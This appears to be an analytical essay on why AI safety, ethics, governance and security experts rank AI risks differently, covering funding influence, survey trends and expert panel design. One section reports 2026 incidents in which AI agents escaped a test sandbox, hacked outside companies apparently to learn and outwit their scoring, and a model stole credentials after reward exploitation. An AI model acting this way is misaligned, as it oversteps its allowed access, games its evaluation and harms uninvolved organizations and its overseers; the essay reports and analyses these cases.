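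*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) examines how researchers regard evidence from human participants. It draws on a survey of 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics, and on interviews with 17. The survey respondents were 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers (such as psychologists and people who study fairness empirically), 25 governance researchers and 10 normative researchers, who work on philosophy and ethical theory.

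Respondents rated ways of studying four risks: programmers losing their skills, languages disappearing, biased decisions, and human extinction. Some methods involved people, such as testing a change with users, and others didn't, such as building an automated benchmark. For a serious risk that already exists, sociotechnical researchers rated the methods involving people 0.74 points higher than the others on a five-point scale. The gap was about 0.42 points among technical researchers and 0.50 among governance researchers, although the difference between governance and sociotechnical researchers could be due to chance. For a serious future risk, the gap was a third of a point smaller in every group, so technical researchers rated the two kinds of method almost equally. The normative group was too small to compare.

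The interviews partly support the complaint about anecdotes. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher said that careful work with only ten people could teach a lot, but that the field was obsessed with scale. But survey respondents showed no significant preference for quantitative over qualitative methods when asked which they would like to use.

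All the groups wanted to do more research with people than they did, and the biggest obstacles were time and money. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000. Studies with people may therefore be scarce more because they are slow and expensive than because researchers doubt them. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, and researchers who distrust studies with people may have been less likely to take part.

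The groups didn't differ significantly in how serious they considered the four risks, although 93 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Governance researchers rated the risks as more imminent, however. Bo and colleagues attribute this to a habit of anticipating risks before they fully materialize, but respondents were estimating how likely it was that each risk had already appeared. The governance researchers may have needed less evidence to conclude that it had.

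## Whether funding and employers predict experts' priorities

Experts can share their funders' priorities for several reasons, but critics of each group say that funding shapes its priorities. Critics of safety researchers say that these researchers depend on a few rich donors who fear superintelligence, and critics of academic ethics research point to grants from technology companies.

Suppose researchers at an AI company worry less about loss of control than researchers at universities do. People who worried less may have been more willing to take the job (self-selection). The company may also have preferred to hire them, just as a funder may prefer applicants who share its views. Or the job may have changed what they believe, or only what they are willing to say.

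Funding influences experts only if it changes what they think or say. But a funder's choice of whom to support can distort a whole field's priorities even without that influence. If only people with one view get salaries, students and time to publish, that view will dominate the literature even if nobody changes their mind.

### How to tell selection from influence

The most useful data would come from surveying the same people before and after they change employers. In the invented figures below, researchers rate their concern about loss of control from 1 to 5, and some move from a university to a company between two surveys.

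| | Movers, before | Movers, after | Stayers, before | Stayers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Influence | 4.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

A single survey after the move would find the same gap of 0.9 in both cases. The effect of the job is the movers' change minus the stayers' change:

Selection only: (3.0 − 3.2) − (3.9 − 4.1) = 0

Influence: (3.0 − 4.1) − (3.9 − 4.1) = −0.9

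Subtracting the change in stayers' views from the change in movers' views removes the effect of anything that influenced everybody, such as reassuring new research. The method fails if people move because their worries are already fading, so it needs several surveys before the move to check for this. Comparing anonymous answers with signed ones would help show whether the job changed people's beliefs or only their statements. Records of who applied and who got an offer would separate the applicants' choices from the company's.

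Researchers could estimate the effect of grants by comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off. Suppose a foundation scores proposals and funds those with at least 70 points. Applicants who scored 69 and 71 are nearly alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the grant. If those just above the cut-off spend 60% of their time on loss of control five years later and those just below spend 45%, the grant raised that share by about 15 percentage points. This comparison measures the grant's effect on people's work, and the foundation would have to ask them separately about their beliefs. The method also needs a funder that scores proposals and follows the scores.

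No published study of AI researchers appears to use either design. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that safety and ethics research may have fundamentally different funding sources, but they leave the study of incentives to sociologists and anthropologists.

### Toxicologists and nuclear waste

Research on other risks shows how large the differences between employers can be. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic) summarizes a survey of 170 American toxicologists that Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic published in 1992. Two later surveys repeated some of that survey's questions. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) reports answers from 150 of the 490 members of the Canadian toxicology society, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports answers from 312 of the 857 members of the British one.

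One statement said that if a study finds a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. The table shows how many toxicologists agreed:

| Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

The gap between industry and universities ranges from about 27 percentage points in the United States to 10 in Britain. The Canadian and British samples are small enough that either gap alone could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why all three surveys found a gap in the same direction.

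The toxicologists also rated a more general statement, that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. In Britain, 51.7% of those in industry agreed, compared with 36.9% of academics. So toxicologists in industry trusted animal tests more than academics did in general, but less when a test found cancer. Neil and colleagues report a similar reversal in the United States. An employer's interest in selling chemicals could explain this pattern, but a general distrust of animal tests can't.

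Expertise could also explain it. Cancer tests often give animals very high doses, and 78% of all the British respondents thought such tests overestimate the danger because people's exposure is much lower. Toxicologists in industry had more experience with product testing, which may have made them more aware of this problem.

In Britain, women were more likely to agree with the cancer statement, and they made up 38% of the academics but only 23% of those in industry. This difference probably explains little of the 10-point gap. Even if women were 20 points more likely to agree, it would account for only about 3 points.

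British academics were also more likely than toxicologists in industry to rate alcohol and suntanning as risky. A chemical company gains little if its staff think suntanning is safe, so this difference seems to reflect selection or background more than loyalty to an employer. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the differences between employers are real but that separating their causes would take further research.

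Experts' fields can matter as well. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. The differences were statistically significant, but in a sample this large even a modest difference can be, such as a gap of about six percentage points between two groups of 500. Life scientists may also work for different employers than nuclear engineers do, so a study of the effect of either field or employer has to account for the other.

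In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, the closest comparison for AI, about the same share of university and industry researchers named existential risk as their main worry. This suggests that the type of employer predicts little, but the question may have been too general to reveal a difference. In Canada, responses to the general statement about animal tests barely differed by employer, and the gap appeared only when a test result was unfavorable to a product. A similarly specific question for AI would be whether a model that deceives its testers in a laboratory will also deceive its users.

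### Donors and AI safety

Silva describes AI safety as an insular community that has developed mainly outside universities and has overlapping funding networks. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which examines online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that the community's efforts to recruit people and to produce knowledge reinforce each other.

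They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group and reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Discussions on the community's forums persuade her to work on AI risk, so she takes a job at a technology company and reads the forums' safety papers in her spare time. At each step she meets people who already share the community's concerns. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which draws on this work, warns that close networks and a reliance on reputation could produce a monoculture.

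Some of this selection is deliberate. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* is a forum post by a staff member at Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The staff member's team tries to get more talented people working to prevent global catastrophes, and it has funded training programs, career advice and university groups. Like the ERA:AI fellowship, these programs both attract worried people and teach them. To separate these effects, a study would have to survey applicants before they started and follow those who were turned away.

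Safety researchers can reply that the concern came before most of the money. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about it long before the field had large donors, and AI Impacts found concern about extinction among machine-learning researchers in general, so donors can't be the only source of the concern. Funding may still explain why so many people can work on it full time, and why some approaches get more attention than others.

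The collapse of one donor could have tested whether funding shapes experts' priorities. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund committed large sums to work on the long-term future, and it dissolved after his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt. Its grantees lost a funder for reasons unrelated to their views, so a move to other topics would suggest that the money had shaped their work. Ahmed and colleagues report that the community remained strong, but it still had other donors. ChatGPT also came out within weeks of the bankruptcy, so a simple comparison of research before and after could not separate the effects of the two events.

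Figures for AI safety funding are poor. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, an unverified summary, puts the foundation's total spending on AI safety at $336 million, about 60% of the field's external funding, with about $50 million of it spent in 2024. If the percentage is right, total external funding was about $560 million, and researchers who disagreed with the foundation had few other sources of external funding. But AI safety received less than a tenth of the more than $4 billion that the foundation has directed in grants since 2014.

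Comparable current totals for government and company funding are hard to find, so it is impossible to say how much of each field's work depends on which kind of funder. The balance may also change soon. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, a 2026 forum post, predicts unprecedented funding from the new OpenAI foundation and from sales of Anthropic and OpenAI shares. Donors who still own such shares would be funding research that could lower the value of their investments.

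### Company money in ethics research

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched the public records of computer-science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted a professor as working on ethics if she had published at least one paper on AI's ethics or social impact between January 2015 and April 2020.

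| Professors with known funding | Received a grant or award from a company | Had any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All of computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Ethics of AI | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

A tie could be a grant, support during graduate school, or a job at any time, even an internship. The 97% is probably too high because one line on a website is enough to establish a tie, but ruling one out takes a fairly complete record. The researchers couldn't classify another 16 ethics professors, and if none of them had a tie, the share would be 65%.

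The professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have received company grants than AI professors in general. Companies may therefore have been paying for AI research rather than trying to influence ethicists in particular. The sample also leaves out the lawyers, philosophers and sociologists who do much of the work in ethics.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that people who need grants will adapt their questions to funders' views, for instance by treating fairness as a mathematical problem. They don't claim that companies intend to influence academics. Fairness dominated the early FAccT conferences, and Google sponsored each of the first three. But public datasets also made fairness easy to study, and Abdalla and Abdalla count financial ties without comparing the work of professors with and without such ties.

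Abdalla and Abdalla reject the argument, often made by funded researchers, that peer review protects them from bias. They point out that medicine has peer review too, and health researchers still don't consider tobacco money safe. They also note that Google itself questioned a critic's research because Oracle, a competitor, had funded it. The evidence is more direct for researchers employed by a company. Leaked documents show that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on some topics, which influences what researchers say, whatever they believe.

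Researchers' funding sources can also correlate with their topics without any bias. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examines which kinds of safety research AI companies are likely to do themselves, partly to help governments and philanthropists decide what else needs support. If donors fund what companies neglect, donor-funded and company-funded researchers will study different risks even when they agree about which risks matter most.

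### Company employees and "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of AI companies have incentives both to understate AI's risks and to emphasize them. Their salaries and shares give them a reason to play down dangers that could delay a product. But critics argue that warnings about powerful AI help to sell it, because a system that might threaten humanity must be impressive. Strict rules could also protect the largest companies from smaller competitors.

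On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if this ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The number later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

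In the letter, more than a thousand people who work at AI companies publicly support a way to slow the industry down. This counts against the idea that employees only say what helps their employer's sales. So do the gloomier job forecasts of the AI experts in Karger's survey, about half of whom worked in industry.

But signing probably carried little risk. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post that reproduces the text. The signers also asked for a way to slow AI development, without asking anyone to use it yet. If it slowed every company, their competitive positions would stay the same. An employee could sign out of fear, commercial interest, or both.

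An earlier letter was riskier to sign. In it, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. If they were right, employees' public statements understate how worried some of them are.

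The timing of "Pacing the Frontier" suggests that new evidence of risk, and not only pay, motivated the employees. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees' pay presumably hadn't changed that week. But the incident also gave companies a reason to look responsible before governments acted, so a commercial motive is still possible.

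Like the 2023 statement on extinction, the letter could attract people with very different worries, so the signatures can't show how AI company employees rank risks. They also don't show what most employees think. If 10,000 people had the chance to sign, the 1,324 who signed would be 13%, and the rest may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never read the letter. All the signatories worked at AI companies, so the letter provides no comparison with academics or economists.

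An anonymous survey of everyone at these companies would be more informative, especially if it followed people after they left. Former employees no longer need a manager's approval, although many may still own shares.

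## How each field's priorities changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months people in every field had tried the same system. The release is therefore a partial test of why the fields disagree. Their rankings of AI risks should have moved closer together if they had differed mainly for lack of evidence about capable AI, and stayed apart if the fields disagreed because of their values or institutions.

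The test is imperfect, partly because new people entered every field. Suppose 40 of a field's 100 researchers worry about losing control of AI. If 100 more join and 80 of them worry, the share who worry rises from 40% to 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Shared evidence can also leave a gap in place, or even widen it, when everyone reasons correctly. Suppose one researcher gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 20%. Both think that a system like ChatGPT is twice as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, each of them doubles the odds:

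1%: odds of 1 to 99 become 2 to 99, or about 2%

20%: odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 4, or about 33%

The gap grows from 19 percentage points to 31. Evidence that was 1,000 times as likely in the first world would bring them to 91% and 99.6%, but a chatbot that writes good essays is much weaker evidence than that. A gap that lasted after 2022 could therefore still come from missing evidence.

### Four surveys of machine-learning researchers

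Machine-learning researchers are the only group with a long series of comparable survey answers. AI Impacts surveyed them twice before ChatGPT and twice after, with almost identical questions in the first three surveys. It ran the fourth in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures below for that survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

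| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Conferences and journals sampled | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Median probability of extinction or a similar outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The 2016 probability comes from a different question from the later figures. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents estimated the chances of five long-run outcomes, assuming that machines could already do everything better and more cheaply than people. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The later figures are for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit.

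ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were fourteen months apart. In that time the researchers' expected date for machines that outperform people moved 12 years closer, but their median probability of extinction stayed at 5%. They seem to have treated the timing and the danger of such machines as separate questions. A safety researcher might find this odd, because an earlier arrival leaves less time to make the machines safe.

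The doubling of the median in 2024 probably exaggerates the change in opinion. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and a median can jump when many people answer in round numbers. If 48% of respondents answer 10% or more and the rest answer 5% or less, the median is 5%, but it doubles if three more people in every hundred move up to 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023, depending on the wording. In 2024, the share was 51% across all the versions. One of the three versions had already produced a median of 10% in 2023, so changing the wording can move the median as much as it moved between the two surveys.

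The surveys also reached different people. In 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied, down from 15% the year before. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The 2023 survey included eleven scenarios, according to the Time article *Katja Grace*. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% held this view of authoritarian control of populations, growing inequality, and dangerous groups using AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses. Only 46% held it of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

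The researchers gave extinction a higher probability than before but still ranked several other harms above it. When asked which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one and 34% a slower one, though the share who chose "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%.

Because these surveys cover only machine-learning and general AI authors, the evidence on the other fields comes from public statements and research topics.

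### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It warned about propaganda and lost jobs as well as losing control of civilization.

The letter cited a 2021 FAccT paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which had warned that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training data, and produce fluent text without understanding it. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on the paper, replied to the letter within days. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought that hype and fear overshadowed them. In their view, the harm comes from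 what people and companies do with AI, including exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. They wanted rules that would make companies disclose how they build their systems and hold them responsible for the results.

This was four months after ChatGPT's release, and both sides saw the chatbot as confirmation of their views. Someone worried about losing control could point to how quickly the systems had improved. Gebru and her colleagues could point out that companies had built the kind of system they had warned about two years earlier. They had studied language models well before the public noticed them, so a lack of evidence about the technology can't explain their position. But people who write open letters tend to hold firm views, and less committed members of either field may have changed their priorities more.

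The new systems changed some prominent researchers' minds. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement on extinction that month. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, remained unconvinced because he thinks language models lack abilities that human-level intelligence requires. The three men had similar training and saw the same systems, so their disagreement comes from how they interpret the evidence rather than from their field or their access to evidence.

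### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of the two 2023 statements argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, then asked about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

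This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so fear of extinction leaves less for other harms. The AI Impacts surveys also fit poorly with that version. Jimmys Post's *There’s a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, apparently a copy of a news article, reports that 70% or more of respondents in 2023 thought each of the five leading harms deserved substantial or extreme concern. The shares were about the same in 2024, when respondents' median estimate of the probability of extinction was higher.

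But critics are often more concerned about institutions, where attention really is limited. A parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings on AI a year can add one on extinction only by dropping another or finding more time. A foundation's budget and a doctoral student's next three years are limited in the same way. Hoes and Gilardi studied how the public responded to headlines in an experiment, which can't show what happens to grants or legislation. Testing the concern about institutions would require tracking whether funding for work on discrimination fell, or grew more slowly than it otherwise would have, as funding for work on loss of control grew.

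Talk of extinction may not dominate for long. According to a Bloomberg article republished by Insider.gr, for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, attention was mainly on AI's economic promise and risks, and people who predicted catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument.

### What changed in each field's research

After ChatGPT, more ethics researchers began studying language models. Huang and colleagues (2024), for example, had members of the public help decide how a language model should behave. For many ethics researchers, the system they studied changed more than the harm they looked for. A researcher who used to test whether hiring software preferred men's résumés can ask a chatbot to rank the same résumés. Chatbots also raised problems that a hiring tool hardly could, such as users becoming emotionally dependent on them.

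Economists gave more attention to severe disruption, though they had considered it before. In a 2015 working paper, William Nordhaus asked whether computers were about to cause explosive growth and concluded from the available data that they were not. More recent work can use data from AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines whether AI systems could speed up the development of their successors. As evidence that they could, it cites a test in which an Anthropic model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. It also cites a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's researchers reported, but says that figure is likely too high.

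*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites another study from that summer, co-written by Anton Korinek, on when automated AI research would produce explosive growth. But a few papers don't show that most economists have changed their views. On average, the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey still gave rapid progress by 2030 only a 14% chance. Even an economist who expects explosive growth may care most about who gets the income.

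Security specialists had spent years studying attacks on AI models. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), for instance, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign so that an image classifier mistook it for a speed limit sign. As models became able to write code and use other software, specialists also had to consider attacks carried out with AI. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese government had used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organizations. The British tests in which GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated network are part of this newer work.

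The older work remains necessary, because a criminal may have to get past a model's safeguards before using it to attack someone else. Of all the changes, this one best fits the missing-evidence explanation. Security specialists already accepted a working attack as proof, so they took AI-assisted attacks seriously once someone had produced one, without needing new values.

### The agent incidents of 2026

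In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without the testers' knowledge. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarizes their findings that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to outwit it.

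Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed badly configured tests going back to April. In August, researchers described a model that broke out of a simulated environment and stole credentials after training in which it could exploit flaws in its reward. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that this happened in a controlled experiment, so it is weaker evidence about real systems than the attack on Hugging Face.

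Safety researchers had long predicted part of this. Nobody told the agents to attack a company, but doing so helped them pursue their goal. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit on large-scale AI risks, warns in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that the more decisions people hand over to AI, the more power it has. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

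Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that the risk from current models was low, so his estimate depends on what he expects of later ones. It is unclear how much the incidents influenced him, because he was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and nobody seems to have recorded Hubinger's estimate in both June and September.

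To a security specialist, the attack looks like a failure of containment. It also reveals a motive, which threat models of AI systems usually lack. If the agents attacked to find out how the test was scored, a specialist can identify the other systems that hold that information and cut off access to them. Specialists can read the attack this way without taking a view on extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of critical systems at the AI Now Institute, has complained that people often discuss extinction without measurable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous testing. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, which summarizes expert views published in WIRED, reports that her main worry is the use of AI models in nuclear operations.

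Ethics researchers' views of the incidents are harder to document. Applied here, the reasoning in Gebru and her colleagues' 2023 reply would put the focus on OpenAI rather than its agents. The company chose to run hundreds of hacking agents behind a barrier that didn't hold, and the attack hit another company that had never agreed to take part. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, a newsletter piece published that September, Kohout (2026) treated the headlines about extinction as a product of the technology industry's ideology. She has built and researched AI systems, but one commentator can't represent ethics researchers, and she wrote more about the headlines than the attack.

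These readings are compatible, since the agents could have pursued a goal in a way nobody intended while OpenAI contained them badly and put outsiders at risk. The fields differ over what to fix first. A safety researcher would want to know why 700 agents joined in, because a better barrier might only delay a more capable system. A security specialist would repair the barrier, and an ethics researcher would ask who compensates Hugging Face and who can forbid the next test.

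The experts in WIRED's collection also named different dangers. Biologist Steph Guerra chose engineered pathogens, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor chose a temporary advantage for cyberattackers, and Natalie Foster, who runs an economic policy group, chose the effect of automation on workers. The editors probably wanted a variety of answers, but most of the experts agreed that safeguards aren't keeping up with the technology.

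The Cybernews poll from early October gives an idea of what AI researchers thought after the incidents. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% of the 103 respondents saw malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, and 28.2% chose structural effects such as economic upheaval and concentrated power. Fewer chose systems that pursue goals people didn't intend, even though there had been a vivid example that summer. With so few respondents, the order of the first two could easily be due to chance.

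More than half wanted to slow or pause development of the most powerful models. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, only 34% had preferred slower progress. The incidents may explain part of that difference, but the two surveys asked different people different questions.

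## How mixed panels combine experts who disagree

Separate surveys of different fields are hard to compare because the people, questions and dates differ. A mixed panel puts experts from several fields through one procedure and combines their answers. The organizers must still decide whom to invite, which risks to list, who rates each risk, how much the experts see of each other's answers and how to combine the answers. Any of these decisions can change which risk ranks first.

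In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts from 37 countries first rated the 24 risks in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November. Most of them (214, or 79%) completed all three rounds.

Each expert rated severity by spreading 100 percentage points across the scale's five levels of harm for the period to 2030. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and companies take no new measures. Power centralization is the risk that AI concentrates wealth and power among the people who own or control it.

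| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average probability of catastrophe | 95% interval | Experts in this risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 71 |

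The severity scores differ by at most 0.05 points, so the order within this group means very little.

For 18 of the 24 risks, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10%. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. A single disaster could also count under several headings.

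### Whom the organizers invite

To qualify, an expert needed either two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or policy think tank, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. A junior analyst at a safety organization could therefore qualify, while a labor economist with one influential paper on automation might not.

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people by emailing a database of authors and conference attendees and by asking participants to nominate colleagues. Of these, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other experts nominated themselves or heard about the study through professional networks. If all 163 are among the final 272, these other experts made up 40% of the panel, and there is no response rate for them.

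Nominations can unbalance a panel. Suppose it starts with 50 safety researchers and 50 ethics researchers. If each safety researcher brings in two colleagues from the same field and each ethics researcher brings in one, safety researchers end up with 60% of the seats.

A panel's membership can also affect its answers to questions that seem factual. MIT's project page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists practitioners from financial services and other large companies among the participants. The panel rated finance as one of the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risks. That may be correct, but people who work at banks probably know more about the risks to banks than about the risks to other businesses, such as farms.

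The organizers chose risk specialists over forecasters with measured track records, and they acknowledge that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million.

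People who leave a panel can change its results too. If 80 of 100 experts rate a risk 4 and the other 20 rate it 1, the average is 3.4. If 15 of the 20 then lose patience with the majority and drop out, the average rises to 3.8 without anyone changing their mind.

### Which risks are on the list

The 24 categories come from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a review of earlier lists of AI risks that groups the risks into seven domains. The collection has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Three of the 24 categories cover discrimination and toxic content, six cover social, economic and environmental harm, and six cover failures of AI systems themselves.

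More categories don't necessarily help a field. Each expert could name up to three top concerns, so splitting a worry into two categories could also split its votes. Disinformation and influence at scale got 22.1%, and the loss of a shared reality got 21.6%. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. A single category combining the first two would have beaten it unless more than three-quarters of the experts who chose the loss of a shared reality also chose disinformation. Weapons and cyberattacks might also have lost first place if it had been split in two.

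The list also includes both causes and their effects. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Slattery calling competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to races and unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because its consequences belonged under the risks that follow from it. These two experts could expect the same future and still count the same harm under different risks. Experts from a field that looks for the causes of harm in institutions may count more of it under governance failure.

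### Who rates each risk

The most important design choice was to have only self-described specialists rate each risk's severity, which left between 34 and 163 raters per risk. An invented panel with equal numbers of safety and ethics researchers shows how this can change a ranking. The figures are average probabilities of catastrophe:

| Risk | Safety researchers | Ethics researchers | Everyone rates | Only specialists rate |
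|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 20% | 2% | 11% | 20% |
| Discrimination | 8% | 18% | 13% | 18% |

When everyone rates both risks, discrimination comes first. When only specialists rate them, loss of control comes first and both probabilities go up.

Asking specialists makes sense because somebody who studies hiring software may have no idea how likely an AI system is to help with a bioweapon, and averaging in that person's guess adds noise. Rating all 24 risks in full would also have taken a long time. But people tend to specialize in risks that already worry them, and someone who thinks loss of control is a fantasy has little reason to become an expert in it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may have been especially concerned about their own subjects.

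Some skeptics did take part. One expert who had published on AI welfare thought it exceedingly unlikely, though not impossible, that current methods would produce a conscious system.

In a second scenario, in which governments and companies take cost-effective measures, raters gave environmental harm a 12% probability of catastrophe, the same as for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, so one person moving from 0% to 100% would raise the average by about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points with 120 raters.

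The question about top concerns avoided this problem because everyone could choose from the full list. After weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choices were power centralization (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality (21.6% each). Nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose even the most common concern.

Saeri and colleagues write that all 272 experts answered this question, but the percentages fit 213 people instead, about as many as finished all three rounds. If 213 answered, 57 chose weapons and cyberattacks and 46 chose the loss of a shared reality. Twelve more votes would have put the loss of a shared reality first, so inviting a few more people who study misinformation could have changed the top choice.

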